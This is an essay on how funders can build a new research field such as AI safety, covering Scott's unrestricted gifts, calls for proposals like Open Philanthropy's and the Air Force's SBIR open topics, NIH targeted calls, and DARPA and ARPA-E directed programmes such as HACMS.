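American charities have to file detailed tax returns, which can be used to check the survey. Smith Arrillaga and colleagues found that recipients' spending had grown by nearly 50% two years after the gift, against about 25% at charities of similar size, field and sources of income. But Scott's team looked for successful organisations, which may already have been growing faster.

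*How do nonprofits use cash windfalls?* (Walsh, 2025) dealt with this problem more carefully. Walsh matched each of 567 charities that had received gifts between 2020 and 2022, worth $8.4 million on average, with four others that had similar spending, donations, grants and staff numbers over the previous four years. The two groups had moved in parallel since 2012, so she attributed the gap that opened afterwards to the gifts. She could still be wrong if Scott's team had noticed something that tax returns leave out, such as a talented new director.

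For every $100 of Scott's average gift, recipients raised an extra $64 from other donors and governments and spent an extra $106 by the end of the second year after the gift. Her gifts therefore seem to have attracted other funding, at least for a while. However, a doctoral thesis by Yonce, *Unrestricted Cash Windfalls and Nonprofit Operating Outcomes*, found that unrestricted windfalls more generally tended to precede lower contributions. One possible explanation is that a gift from Scott is also a public endorsement, unlike a windfall from a less famous source.

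Advocates of unrestricted grants often say that donors who refuse to pay for offices, accounting and savings keep charities weak, a problem known as the "nonprofit starvation cycle". If that were true of Scott's recipients, they should have spent a larger share of their money on these things once they were free to. Walsh found no such change, even among charities that had relied most on restricted grants. However, her estimate for cash and other liquid savings leaned towards larger reserves and was too imprecise to rule out a real increase. It therefore doesn't clearly contradict Smith Arrillaga and colleagues, who found that recipients held twice as many months of expenses in reserve as similar charities.

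Neither study compared Scott's gifts with restricted gifts of the same size. An organisation that receives most of a year's budget in one gift will probably do more whatever the conditions, so the studies provide a lot of evidence about the effects of large gifts but little about the benefit of leaving them unrestricted. A staff member at the Trust-Based Philanthropy Project, which promotes unrestricted giving, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that the big challenge was to demonstrate the positive effects of unrestricted and multi-year grants.

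### Did recipients collapse when the money ended?

The drawback that foundation leaders mentioned most often, named by 62% in the 2024 survey, was a "funding cliff", where a charity expands, spends the gift and then has to shrink. Only 7% of recipients expected a lot of difficulty covering the costs they had taken on, though another 21% expected some. Charities that received their money in 2020 were no more worried than later recipients.

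However, only 15% of all recipients had spent everything, and the median 2020 recipient had spent 60% of its gift. Fortune (2025) rightly reported that the feared consequences had not happened, "at least not yet".

Walsh's figures suggest that a cliff might come between four and five years after the gift. After two years, the average recipient had $58 left for every $100 of the gift, having raised another $64 and spent $106. By then it was spending $50 a year more than similar charities and raising about $26 more, so if this continued, the remainder would shrink by about $24 a year. It would run out sooner if other donors lost interest. Among recipients whose main business is making grants, private donations had already fallen below the expected level by the second year, and government grants had replaced them.

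On this projection, the money from gifts made between 2020 and 2022 would run out between about 2025 and 2027. Nobody has yet observed a general collapse, but neither study has data that late. Later data will also be hard to interpret, because in 2025, for the first time, most of Scott's gifts went to organisations she had funded before, many of them hit by government cuts (The Chronicle of Philanthropy (2026)). One of them, Achieve Atlanta, which helps students pay for college, received $8 million in 2022 and another $8 million in 2026, according to International Business Times' *MacKenzie Scott Gives $12.5 Million to Two Georgia Nonprofits*. If such charities don't shrink, it may be because Scott gave again before they had to, and if they do, government cuts may be the cause.

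### How common is multi-year unrestricted support?

Devex reports that the Center's researchers found only about 20% of grants were unrestricted before 2020. Walsh gives higher figures, 30% of foundation grants in 2016 and 42% in 2022. The two probably counted differently, and their figures don't show how many of the unrestricted grants lasted several years.

In 2024, 52% of foundation leaders told Smith Arrillaga and colleagues that their own foundation should give more large, multi-year, unrestricted grants. Asked why it didn't, 29% of this group said they were already exploring the idea or wanted to expand it. Another 24% said they had too little money, and 24% feared the financial risk of promising future years' funds. A 2020 study by the Center had found more basic reasons, either that such grants did not fit the foundation's approach or that nobody had made them a priority.

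Foundations may now be giving more unrestricted money. When the Center surveyed 227 foundation leaders in 2025, 42% said they had given more unrestricted grants than in previous years, but only 28% said they had given more multi-year ones (The Chronicle of Philanthropy). Scott may have had little to do with this, since only 7% of leaders in the 2024 survey said her approach had influenced their own to at least some extent. Grantees may therefore be free to spend a grant as they like but have the money for only a year.

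### Objections and replies

Some critics think grantees who don't have to report will spend money carelessly. About 20% of foundation leaders expected charities to be less accountable for such grants, while about 60% expected no difference. Defenders reply that the funder has already checked the organisation, and that a charity should answer to the people it serves rather than to its donors.

Walsh's evidence on pay bears on this objection. Two years after the gift, the highest-paid employee at the average recipient earned 9% more than expected from the comparison group, the next four earned 13.6% more, and other staff earned 5.8% more. If the raises were permanent and the extra donations were not, the top five people would eventually receive 23 cents of every dollar of the gift and the extra donations. Walsh reads this as a sign that restrictions had kept managers from diverting money to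 themselves, but she did not test whether higher pay kept good people or improved their work. The second- to fifth-highest-paid employees got raises of about $13,000 each, on salaries averaging $96,000, and many of these employees may have been underpaid. A funder worried about this could ask for the salaries of senior staff, which are mostly public, without restricting the grant.

Funders also learn from grantees' reports. One foundation leader pointed out that without them, other funders can't learn how unrestricted grants affect an organisation. Reporting matters more in research than in running a food bank, because a safety laboratory's failed experiments are useful to other laboratories. A funder could leave the spending unrestricted and ask only that grantees publish what did not work.

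Another objection is that trust favours organisations the funder already knows. Advocates reply that applications do too, because they reward groups with professional fundraisers and friends on foundation boards. Several leaders of colour among Scott's recipients said that large funders had ignored them for years. Quiet research can find such groups if the researchers look widely, but an overlooked group cannot put itself forward. In addition, 46% of foundation leaders complained that Scott's selection process lacked transparency. In 2023 her organisation added an open call for community-led groups, with a written application in several stages, and made 361 grants through it. The Center's studies left these grants out, so they don't compare grantees whom Scott's team found with grantees who applied.

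Bridgespan has also heard complaints that the approach means handing over money with no questions asked, which is inaccurate because "do the homework" is one of the six practices. A fairer complaint it has heard is that the approach is less strategic. A funder that gives this way can still choose grantees strategically, but it can't make sure that anybody works on a particular gap.

### Where there is nobody to trust yet

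Scott's recipients were large, established charities. They had a median budget of $7 million and 50 staff, whereas most American non-profits spend $500,000 a year or less. Only 8% of surveyed recipients described themselves as research organisations. Nayak, Waldron and colleagues (2024), at Bridgespan, call big unexpected gifts "testaments to organizations' long track records of impact". A new field has few organisations with long track records. MATS had no permanent full-time staff when it began, and would have failed a test that required several years of results, stable finances and experienced leaders.

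Established grantees would not necessarily fill the gaps in a new field either. They do start new work with unrestricted money. In the Center's survey, 61% had spent some of the gift on new programmes or planned to, about as many as had used it to improve existing ones. But they choose that work to suit their own mission. A funder that gave unrestricted money to the non-profit that runs the AI Incident Database might get a better database, but would have no reason to expect a body that investigates accidents inside AI companies.

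A grantee may also run out of good ways to use the money. Charities that mainly provide services more than doubled the share of their spending passed on to other organisations and individuals, though from a low base. Walsh infers that each further dollar spent on their own work achieved less. A food bank can pass money to churches and other food banks, but the first laboratory in a new field may have nobody to pass it to.

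Mistakes also do more damage when there are few grantees. Scott has funded more than 2,000 organisations, so if one in fifty wastes its gift, the other 98% are unaffected. If a funder gives most of its money to the only three groups in a field and one of them goes wrong, the field loses a third of its organisations. Such a funder also gives three directors a great deal of influence over what everyone else works on.

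Funders of new fields can still give money with few restrictions. Some give individual scientists long, flexible grants, and Open Philanthropy gave general support to CSET, a policy research centre in Washington, when it was just starting. In both cases funders have to judge people without years of accounts and results to examine, which takes more staff time and guesswork than checking an established charity. They can reduce both by starting with a small grant for a stated project and loosening the conditions as the grantee builds a record. The first grant towards what became MATS was only $250,000, so the loss would have been small if nothing had come of it. Once MATS had several groups of graduates, a funder could see where they had gone to work before deciding how much freedom to give it.

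## Writing a call for proposals

If a funder knows nobody in a field whom it would trust with unrestricted money, it can advertise for projects instead. A request for proposals (RFP) falls between waiting for ideas and designing them, and the funder can bring it closer to either by how it writes the call.

### What the funder has to decide

Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) illustrates most of the choices involved in writing a call for proposals. The funder, now Coefficient Giving, expected to spend about $40 million on technical research over five months, and listed 21 areas in which it wanted proposals. Its staff starred eight favourites, such as finding inputs that make a model misbehave in ways its developers clearly tried to prevent. They said they would set a high bar for three other areas, and advised applicants to avoid these if they had an alternative. They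 expected to fund some ideas outside the list, but gave priority to ideas on it.

The staff admitted that the list was "biased toward areas that our grant evaluators have familiarity with". This may explain why entirely new approaches to aligning AI systems far more capable than people were one of the three areas with a high bar, even though Open Philanthropy thought that every approach then under discussion might fail for such systems. Reviewers can compare two proposals on a familiar problem much more easily than two unfamiliar research agendas, so a funder that wants surprising ideas has to find people who can judge them before it broadens its call.

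A funder must also decide how much information to request at the start. Open Philanthropy first asked for only a 300-word expression of interest, which it aimed to answer within two weeks. It then invited promising applicants to send a research plan and budget, and aimed to decide within roughly two months of receiving them. Grants would range from $50,000 to $5 million and could pay for anything from access to AI models to a new research organisation, though new organisations faced a higher bar.

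A short first stage saves applicants a lot of work. Suppose 400 people apply, a full proposal takes 40 hours to write, and the funder has money for 40 projects. If everyone writes a full proposal, applicants spend 16,000 hours, or 400 for each funded project. If everyone spends two hours on an expression of interest and the funder invites 100 full proposals, they spend 4,800 hours, or 120 for each funded project. This matters because researchers report spending up to 44% of their time writing and reporting on grants, according to the Institute for Progress. But a 300-word expression of interest may be too short to explain an unusual idea, so the funder may reject the best proposals at the stage where it reviews them least carefully.

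Funders also differ in who reviews the proposals. Open Philanthropy relied on its own grant evaluators, and had taken advice from technical advisers when it chose the topics. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research, sends most applications to standing panels of scientists, but convenes a special panel for each targeted call. Thomas Insel, when he directed the NIH's mental health institute, gave as one reason for targeted calls that risky and innovative science may do badly in ordinary review. A new field probably needs a special panel too, because the panels of older fields may see little merit in its questions. But the few people qualified to sit on such a panel may want to apply themselves.

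### Open topics and specified topics in the US Air Force

The best evidence on how narrow a call's topics should be comes from Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR), a US programme through which federal agencies pay small firms to develop technology. The Air Force traditionally asked for specific products, such as a substitute for the silver paint on advanced aircraft. In May 2018 it added open topics, under which a firm could propose any technology it thought the Air Force might need.

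*Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) compared the two kinds of call while they ran side by side. It studied 2,283 firms that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won an SBIR award. Three evaluators scored each proposal independently, and the available budget determined the score a firm needed to win. Firms just above the cutoff were therefore much like those just below it, so any later differences between them are probably due to the award. The researchers followed the firms until January 2023.

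| What happened to the firm later | Effect of winning on an open topic | Effect of winning on a specified topic |
|---|---|---|
| Won a military contract outside SBIR | Up 11.4 percentage points | Down 8.6 points, which could be chance |
| Raised venture capital | Up about 12 points | None |
| Obtained a patent | Up 8.9 points | Down, on weak evidence |
| Obtained a patent that drew on an unusually wide range of fields | Up 7 points | None |
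| Won more SBIR awards | None | Up, on weak evidence |

Open topics did better even though their awards were about $50,000 for three months, compared with $150,000 for nine months on specified topics. With awards of $50,000, the Air Force spent about $440,000 for each additional firm that won a military contract, not counting the larger follow-up awards some winners received. The margins of error are wide, so the sizes of these effects are less reliable than the contrast between the two kinds of topic. Rathje worked for the Air Force, which had an interest in the reform's success, but the conclusions held up in peer review, and Howell and colleagues published the final version in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2025.

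The open topics may have done better partly because they attracted better firms. Their applicants were somewhat younger and smaller, and 9.7% had already raised venture capital, compared with 2.3% of applicants to specified topics. But the results barely changed when Howell and colleagues adjusted for each firm's age, size and technology, and broader specified topics did more good than narrower ones. Among 507 firms that had applied to a specified topic before they applied to an open one, winning the open award raised the chance of a military contract by 15 percentage points. The effect on venture capital was less robust, and disappeared among these firms after the same adjustments. In the worst case the researchers considered, hidden differences between the firms would account for about half of the gap between open and specified topics in contracts and venture capital.

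Howell and colleagues think that open topics worked because firms offered technologies that the military did not know about or did not know it could use. The start-up Anduril won its first government contract, an open award, in 2019 and had at least $756 million in military contracts by the end of 2023. This supports Hayek's argument about the man on the spot, since nobody listing the products the Air Force needed could have known what every small firm was developing.

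Calls with set topics can work. An earlier study by Howell found strong benefits from the Department of Energy's SBIR grants, which have set topics. But those topics are broader than the Air Force's, and in 2019 about half the department's winners had won nothing in the previous three years, compared with a quarter at the Department of Defense. Narrow calls may do worse partly because the same firms learn to win them. A funder can easily check for this by counting how many of its grantees are new to it.

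Some of the Air Force's result will not carry over to a new research field. The firms mostly had a commercial product to adapt, and investors could see from an award that a very rich customer might buy it. Safety researchers seldom have either a product or a customer of that size. The outcomes that Howell and colleagues measured are also more useful to a funder that wants new suppliers than to one that wants a particular gap filled. They counted a later contract even if it was for a different technology, so a firm could count as a success by winning a contract for drones without doing anything about the silver paint.

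An open topic may help a new field most when the field wants to attract people from neighbouring fields. The effects were relatively larger for firms outside the defence industry, and a funder of AI safety probably knows little about what, say, experts on industrial accidents could offer. The funder could keep one open topic in every call, as the Air Force does, and write the others as problems to solve instead of methods to use. For a topic on incident reporting, it might ask how to get companies to disclose serious failures and let applicants decide whether to use software, law or insurance.

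### What it costs to change a scientist's subject

A call can also fail because its intended applicants would rather continue their own work. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, used the NIH's targeted calls to estimate how much money it takes to persuade researchers to switch topics. These calls typically set aside $2–3 million for a topic such as childhood brain tumours, while most NIH money goes to scientists who propose their own subjects.

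Myers used software to measure how closely each scientist's publications matched the text of each call, then looked at who applied. Of about 20 million pairings of a scientist with a call, only about one in 1,800 led to an application. Both money and closeness to their earlier work made scientists more likely to apply, but closeness mattered far more. The effect of being among the closest 1% of scientists was about 100 times that of being at the 80th percentile, according to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020).

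From these choices, Myers estimates that the average new project has to offer a scientist four times as much expected funding to be as attractive as one that is a standard deviation closer to their past work. His example is a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. The closer project would be a trial of a dengue vaccine in monkeys, and the average one would be a vaccine against the monkey equivalent of HIV. This difference is small compared with moving from speech recognition to studying deception in AI models.

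Expected funding is the size of a grant multiplied by the chance of getting it. Suppose a researcher would apply for a familiar project if she had a 20% chance of $500,000, an expected $100,000, but would need an expected $400,000 to apply for a less familiar one. The funder could offer $2 million at the same odds, or keep the grant at $500,000 and raise her chance to 80%. Raising her chance costs much less per grant, and a funder can get close to 80% by encouraging only a few people after the expression of interest, so that they have good odds by the time they do most of the work.

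In *Scientist led or mission oriented*, a summary written before the paper's publication, Myers (2019) estimated that a scientist would expect a total of roughly $4 million before changing 30% of her research, and that changes of this size were common. No ordinary NIH grant was that large.

Money changed what the winners worked on, but only temporarily. Myers compared scientists whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of funding differed because some parts of the NIH had more money to give. Those who won targeted grants published more, and their papers were closer to what the call had asked for, but both effects faded after four to five years. A funder that wants scientists to stay in its field should therefore plan what happens to them after the first grant. Even so, Myers thinks the productivity of the scientists who apply may more than offset the extra cost of targeted calls.

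Choosing the topic doesn't determine the results of the research either. In the lecture slides *The Economics of Science*, Myers (2024) reports that half the patents that came from additional NIH money were for diseases other than the intended one. Azoulay and Li make a similar point with the leukaemia drug Gleevec and the RSA algorithm for securing digital messages. Both built on general research in genetics and theoretical computer science that public funders had supported without these results in mind. Two successes are little evidence of how often general grants lead to anything so useful, but the patent figure suggests that choosing a topic gives a funder only loose control over the results, even when it gets the researchers it wanted.

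If the cost of switching is similar in computer science, a call will draw established researchers most cheaply into the topics nearest their existing work. Four of the eight areas that Open Philanthropy starred were about attacking and defending AI models, a subject machine learning researchers already studied. A funder can also save money by approaching people who have less to give up. Open Philanthropy's call offered start-up money for new university laboratories, and the organisation had a separate programme for people at any career stage who wanted to move into the field. In 2019 Myers knew of no grant from a major scientific funder that paid scientists just to change their focus.

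Some of the NIH's costs are specific to biology, where a single piece of laboratory equipment often costs more than $100,000. A computer scientist can change subject without replacing a laboratory, though she still loses the advantage of her expertise and reputation. Myers's figures are also averages for scientists who already had careers in biomedicine. A funder building a small field may need only 50 people, and can look for those who were already thinking of moving into it.

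Some research gaps are too far from anyone's earlier work to be filled by a call offering ordinary grants. For example, almost nobody has experience investigating accidents inside AI companies, so applicants would have to move far from what they have done before. A funder that offered ordinary grants for this work should expect few good proposals, but shouldn't conclude that the work is unimportant.

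### Choosing the scientist instead of the topic

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large private funder of biomedical research in the United States, doesn't specify a research topic. It appoints scientists for several years at a time, lets them choose and change their subjects, and tolerates early failures. An ordinary NIH grant lasts a few years, pays for a project the scientist has described in advance, and is hard to renew without results.

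Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011), in *Incentives and Creativity*, compared Howard Hughes investigators with NIH-funded scientists who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers. They gave more weight to the prizewinners who most resembled the investigators, and compared how each group's work changed after the appointments. The investigators published about 40% more papers than the comparison group, and nearly twice as many papers that ranked in the top 1% by citations. They also published more papers that did worse than anything they had written before, and moved into new subjects more often. We would expect this from Karnofsky's argument for hits, since people who are free to fail should have more successes and more failures.

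The comparison depends on the prizewinners being as promising as the investigators, but the institute may have seen promise in its investigators that publication records don't show. The honour of an appointment might also attract citations by itself, though later work found only a small, brief increase in citations to papers that investigators had published before their appointment. A harder problem is that the institute's support lasted longer, gave more freedom and provided more money than an NIH grant, so nobody can tell from this comparison how much of the benefit came from not specifying a topic.

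The larger difficulty for a funder of a new field is that the investigators chose their new subjects themselves, and nothing in the results suggests that they would have moved towards one the funder cared about. A funder could keep some of that freedom and still get work on its own problem by choosing people who already want to work on it, then giving them five or more years and freedom over the method. But as with unrestricted grants, a small field would have few people with long records of achievement to examine, and each failure would do more damage.

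### What AI safety calls have attracted

The AI Safety Fund was a smaller attempt to attract safety research through calls. Four AI developers (Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) and several philanthropists established it in late 2023 with over $10 million. It requested proposals on biosecurity, cybersecurity, the evaluation of AI agents, and synthetic content, and received over 100. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists the 11 winners, who shared more than $5 million. The Forum, an association the four companies founded, has run the fund directly since the original manager, the Meridian Institute, announced its own closure in June 2025.

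If each of the four topics drew 25 proposals and the fund chose the three that reviewers rated highest, the chosen proposals would have an expected quality about 0.8 standard deviations above average, by the earlier calculation about the applicant pool. This assumes that reviewers' ratings have a correlation of 0.5 with true quality. The third-rated proposal would be only about 0.6 above average. A project that the funder thought of itself would only have to beat the weakest proposal it was going to fund, not the best one it received. The average application to one of the NIH's targeted calls was also in a group of about 25, compared with 367 for applications on subjects that scientists chose themselves.

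The winners included established safety organisations, such as Apollo Research and FAR.AI, and universities less closely associated with the field. Morgan State University, for example, received money to compare people's performance on cybersecurity work with and without AI tools. Grantmakers hope that calls will bring in work like this that nobody would otherwise have proposed. Insel said that the NIH used targeted calls to "open up fields that have been relatively neglected" and to build programmes that might not come out of unsolicited applications. NIH staff told Myers that they used them to fill gaps where they had no active grants. But we can't tell from a list of winners whether the call caused the work, since Apollo Research, for example, might have built its monitors for scheming AI agents with other funding.

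Open Philanthropy described its technical call as "partly an experiment" to find out how much demand there was for funding, and encouraged people to apply even if they weren't sure they would accept a grant. The technical team's grants in 2025 came to about four times what it had planned to spend through the call, but that total includes everything the team funded, so it is weak evidence that the call succeeded. One call is also a limited measure of demand, because applicants in early 2025 could also apply elsewhere. Open Philanthropy's page pointed them to calls and competitions run by Schmidt Sciences, the British government's AI institute, the Center for AI Safety and the Foresight Institute.

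The AI Safety Fund plans to spend its remaining money on "narrowly-scoped research projects that target urgent bottlenecks". The Air Force's experience is a reason for caution, though the fund may know more about what AI developers need than the Air Force knew about small firms' technology. The fund's founders run the systems that the research is about, so they have unusually good information but also a reason to prefer some questions to others. Coefficient Giving has moved even further from applicants' ideas, since it closed its AI governance call to look for founders itself. In its solicitations, ARIA asks teams to carry out parts of a plan that its programme director has written.

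Any of these funders could find out cheaply whether its calls create new work by contacting rejected applicants a year or two later, particularly those who had nearly won, and asking whether they had done the project anyway. If most had, the call mainly moved money to people who were going to do the research regardless, and the funder would do better to spend its staff time on topics that had drawn no good proposals. If most had dropped the idea and gone back to their old subjects, the call was probably drawing people into the field, and the funder would have a list of projects it could still fund.

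## Running a directed research programme

When a call brings in no good proposals on a problem, the funder can write the plan itself and pay people to carry out each part. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which develops new technology for the US military, has worked this way for decades. It has no laboratories, so universities and companies do the research under contract. DARPA's *Our Research* describes about 100 programme managers running roughly 250 programmes, which last three to five years on average.

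### Designing the programme

DARPA programme managers usually stay for three to five years, and the agency prints the end date on their badges. Applicants send a programme idea with their CV, according to DARPA's *What is a Program Manager?*. The Computing Research Association's *Serving as a DARPA PM* (2021) explains that, once hired, their main task is to turn an idea into a programme as quickly as possible.

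Short appointments for programme managers bring in new ideas, and managers who will soon leave have no reason to make safe choices to protect a career at the agency. But they may go on to work for an organisation they are now funding, which would create a conflict of interest.

To win approval, managers answer questions that George Heilmeier, DARPA's director in the mid-1970s, used to test proposals. The High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme, which began in 2012, is a good example of how to answer them. Kathleen Fisher, a programming-language researcher, designed it to protect vehicles from hackers. The answers in the table come from her briefing for possible applicants, DARPA's *High Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS)* (2012), and from a later account, *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017).

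| Heilmeier's question | The answer for HACMS |
|---|---|
| What are you trying to do? | Build vehicle software that attackers cannot take over remotely |
| How do people do it today, and what are the limits? | Office computers rely on anti-virus software and patches, which can miss new attacks. Vehicles rely on being isolated or obscure, and patching them may mean a recall |
| What is new, and why might it work? | Write the software together with a mathematical proof that it is correct, which researchers had recently done for two useful programs |
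| Who cares? | The armed forces, and later the makers of cars and medical devices |
| What are the risks? | The proofs may not scale up to a whole vehicle, and they hold only if the assumptions about its hardware and surroundings are right |
| How long will it take? | Four and a half years, in three phases of 18 months |
| What are the mid-term and final exams? | Professional hackers attack the vehicles at the end of each phase |

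The questions also cover what the programme will cost. Former managers don't treat them as a complete test, and one manager, Steven Buchsbaum, described them to The Learning Agency as a "useful conversation starter".

For HACMS, the most important answer was the one about what was new. Formal methods are techniques for proving mathematically that a program does what its specification says. Researchers had promised for decades that these methods would produce secure software, but they had not. By 2012, an Australian team had proved the correctness of seL4, the core of an operating system, and a French researcher had done the same for CompCert, a compiler that translates programs into instructions a machine can run. The tools had also improved. The best program of 2002 for solving a certain kind of logical problem took about 1,000 seconds to solve 80 problems, and the best of 2011 took 40 seconds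 on the same machine. Fisher and colleagues say that seL4 and CompCert were crucial to DARPA's decision to go ahead.

Fisher recognised that a method other people had developed was ready for a larger effort, as Warren Weaver had done with molecular biology.

### Choosing the teams

DARPA briefed potential applicants in February 2012, published the call two days later and accepted proposals until July. It divided the work into five parts, and teams could apply for the ones that suited them. Vehicle makers would supply real military vehicles. Two groups would write verified software, one for operating systems and one for the controls that steer and stabilise a vehicle. A fourth group would combine the pieces, and a fifth, the Red Team, would try to break into the resulting systems.

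The HACMS rules gave DARPA a good deal of control. It would offer contracts and cooperative agreements but no grants, and it could accept part of a proposal and reject the rest. It would also sort the first four groups into design teams itself, so a vehicle maker that applied could end up working with researchers it had never met.

Applicants still had some freedom. DARPA judged each proposal on its own merit, not against a standard plan of work, and researchers could tackle problems that the briefing did not mention. Before proposals came in, Fisher could talk freely to anyone interested, but she could not dictate their solutions.

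Directed programmes often pay several teams to try different approaches to the same target, then drop the weaker ones. HACMS did not do this, and DARPA told applicants that it did not expect to drop any team. ARPA-E, a US Department of Energy agency modelled on DARPA, did fund competing approaches. In 2010 it set out to develop electric-car batteries that would cost $250 per kilowatt-hour, when lithium-ion systems typically cost $800 to $1,200. It put $35 million into the programme, funded ten teams and let them choose the battery chemistry.

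Being able to stop projects early can greatly improve a funder's chance of success. Suppose each project costs $10 million to finish and has a 20% chance of working, and that the first $2 million is enough to show whether it will. With $30 million, a funder that cannot stop projects can afford three, which gives it a 49% chance of at least one success. A funder that can stop them can start 11 for $22 million and spend the other $8 million finishing one that works, which raises the chance to 91%.

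Early results are rarely that clear, though. The funder also needs 11 different approaches, each with a capable team, and a new field may have only two such approaches. The funder's chance of success is then 36% whether or not it can stop projects, so stopping them only saves money.

### What HACMS achieved

HACMS began by testing how vulnerable the original vehicles were. The Red Team had six weeks with the vehicles and their source code, and found serious weaknesses in every vehicle. It could connect to a small quadcopter in flight, make it ignore its operator, crash the operator's computer and take control of the aircraft.

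In the first phase, researchers rewrote most of the quadcopter's software, about 80,000 lines, using languages that rule out common kinds of bugs. They proved that the quadcopter would ignore any message that was malformed or lacked the right credentials. The new version kept almost all of the old one's functions, but only about 80% of its satellite navigation. The Red Team spent another six weeks on it and could not break in.

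The second phase was harder. Real vehicles contain unverified software, so the researchers added an unverified camera program and used seL4 to isolate it. They then gave full control of the isolated section to the Red Team, which destroyed the camera program while the quadcopter was flying but couldn't affect the flight. Boeing's unmanned version of the Little Bird helicopter, which can also carry pilots, passed the same tests 18 months ahead of schedule. According to DARPA's *HACMS*, the Red Team later attacked the helicopter with two test pilots on board, who noticed no difference in how it flew.

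These are unusually good tests for a research programme. The attackers knew the design and the source code, and DARPA had set the tests before work began. But the tests excluded attacks by people with physical access to the vehicle and assumed that the hardware had no faults. Most of the published evidence also comes from DARPA and people who ran the programme.

Verification also took a lot of labour. seL4 has about 10,000 lines of code and took two person-years to write. Proving it correct took another 11 person-years and 480,000 lines of proof, and the team spent nine more person-years on the tools it needed. Fisher and colleagues concluded that most software isn't worth verifying, and that people should verify the parts that protect everything else.

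The last step was to hand the results to users. HACMS researchers worked with managers of other military systems, including ground robots, trucks, satellites and weapons. Each collaboration produced a report on which tools would help, and some also produced a prototype. In *Formal Methods at Scale*, Fisher credits the programme with prompting a clause in a US defence law that ordered the Department of Defense to study its methods.

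A funder can prove that a technology works and still find that nobody has a reason to buy it. Fisher and colleagues hoped that the armed forces would start to require proofs of correctness in their contracts, which would push companies to learn the methods and then use them in products such as insulin pumps. They named two obstacles that the programme could not remove. Few people were expert in formal methods (fewer than 5,000 worldwide, according to a 2006 study), and software companies usually don't pay for the damage their bugs cause.

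Advocates of DARPA's approach strongly emphasise demonstrations like the helicopter flight. Issues in Science and Technology's *Changing the Business of Breakthroughs* argues that demonstrations on a convincing scale change people's minds. Such demonstrations may work better for software security than for other parts of AI safety. Anyone can see that hackers failed to take over a helicopter, but no single test would show that a highly capable AI system will keep doing what people intend.

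The three- to five-year limit can also be too short for a technology to mature. DARPA often deals with this by starting a second programme on the same subject if the first goes well, which *The DARPA Model for Transformative Technologies* calls "multigenerational programs".

### Do managers choose well?

ARPA-E provides the best evidence on this question, because it asks outside experts to score each proposal but lets the programme manager ignore the scores. Goldstein and Kearney (2024), in *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, studied 1,216 proposals that ARPA-E received between 2009 and 2015, of which it selected 31%. Most of the proposals had two to four reviews.

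Goldstein and Kearney measured how often managers overruled the reviewers by working out which proposals would have won if each programme had funded those with the highest average scores. Of 165 projects that had finished by the end of 2015, 55% would not have been funded. If managers had ignored the scores, the figure would have been close to 69%, the share of all proposals that they rejected. Managers therefore gave the scores some weight, but not much.

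When two proposals had the same average score, managers were also more likely to choose the one that reviewers disagreed about. This result was weaker when the researchers looked only at proposals with three or more reviews, but managers' preference for proposals that at least one reviewer had rated very highly was stronger. A low score from another reviewer did not deter them. We would expect this from people looking for Karnofsky's "hits".

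The projects that reviewers would have turned down did as well as the others on early measures, such as publications, patent applications and private investment. This is reassuring, but it doesn't show that managers choose better than reviewers. Nobody funded the high-scoring proposals that managers rejected, so we don't know how those would have done. The reviewers' scores may simply have been poor predictors, and then many ways of choosing would have worked equally well. The measures also stop in 2015, too soon for any project to have transformed the energy system. Kearney is an investor at a firm that backs some companies ARPA-E has funded.

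### How managers changed and ended projects

Besides choosing projects, ARPA-E's managers can change a project's milestones, budget and length, and can end it early. On average, the 165 projects in the sample were supposed to last 2.2 years and cost $2.1 million, but they lasted 2.7 years and cost $2.4 million. The true averages are probably higher, because the sample leaves out any project that a manager had extended beyond 2015.

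Average results don't show what happened to the projects that managers cut. In *Know when to fold 'em*, Goldstein and Kearney (2020) found that managers changed projects often, especially their timelines, and reacted more to poor performance than to strong performance. Projects that lost time or money produced fewer early results than projects that ended up about the same size without a cut. This suggests that managers mostly cut projects that were doing badly, though a cut may also do damage by leading good people to look for other work.

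Goldstein and Kearney concluded that a funder can more safely choose risky projects if it has the power to change them later. A funder that can't stop a project has to be surer about it at the start.

Other agencies have made less use of the power to end projects early. The Advanced Technology Program (ATP), a US government scheme partly inspired by DARPA, paid part of the cost of companies' research. Of the 768 awards that ATP made between 1990 and September 2004, 77 ended early. More than half of these ended for business reasons, such as a change of owner or strategy. Only about 11 (14%) ended for lack of technical progress, or about one in 70 of all awards. Either ATP chose very safe projects or it rarely stopped the ones that weren't working.

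The manager who ends a project may not be the one who chose it. ARPA-E appoints its managers for three years at a time, so someone who spends her first year designing a programme and choosing teams will leave before an average project finishes, unless the agency renews her appointment. A successor may find it easier to stop a failing project because it wasn't her idea, but she may also care less about a good one. After Fisher's time in charge of HACMS, two of her colleagues at DARPA ran it until it ended.

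### Where the model works, and where copies struggled

*Funding Breakthrough Research* (Azoulay, Fuchs, Goldstein and Kearney, 2019) argues that an agency like DARPA is likely to help under three conditions. The research serves a definite mission, the technology is at an early stage where progress is slow but could speed up a great deal, and the innovation system is inefficient, so good ideas fail to reach the people who could develop them. The paper also argues that the agency needs freedom to hire outside the usual rules, and that its managers need authority to design programmes, choose projects and change them.

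HACMS meets all the conditions. The military had a clear need, formal methods were starting to improve quickly, and the people who could prove software correct rarely worked with the people who built helicopters. Some AI safety problems meet the conditions better than others. Many machine learning researchers already study how to attack AI models, so a manager would add little by organising them. A manager may achieve more by bringing AI researchers together with accident investigators, who have had little reason to meet.

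Copies of DARPA have often lacked its independence. The US Department of Homeland Security set up its own version, HSARPA, in the early 2000s, but HSARPA never had the control over its money and staff that DARPA has, and the department soon reorganised it. A private foundation has an advantage because it doesn't need a legislature's permission to let its staff take risks. But it may have no user like the US military, which can buy a technology once it works.

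ARPA-E has done better, but the evidence for its success is mixed. According to Grist, a National Academies study found that $4 billion from the agency had led to more than $20 billion in additional funding and more than 1,400 patents. Funded projects were much more likely than rejected ones to get patents and further investment. But ARPA-E chose those projects because it expected them to do well, and investors may have treated an award as a recommendation, so the comparison exaggerates the effect of ARPA-E's money.

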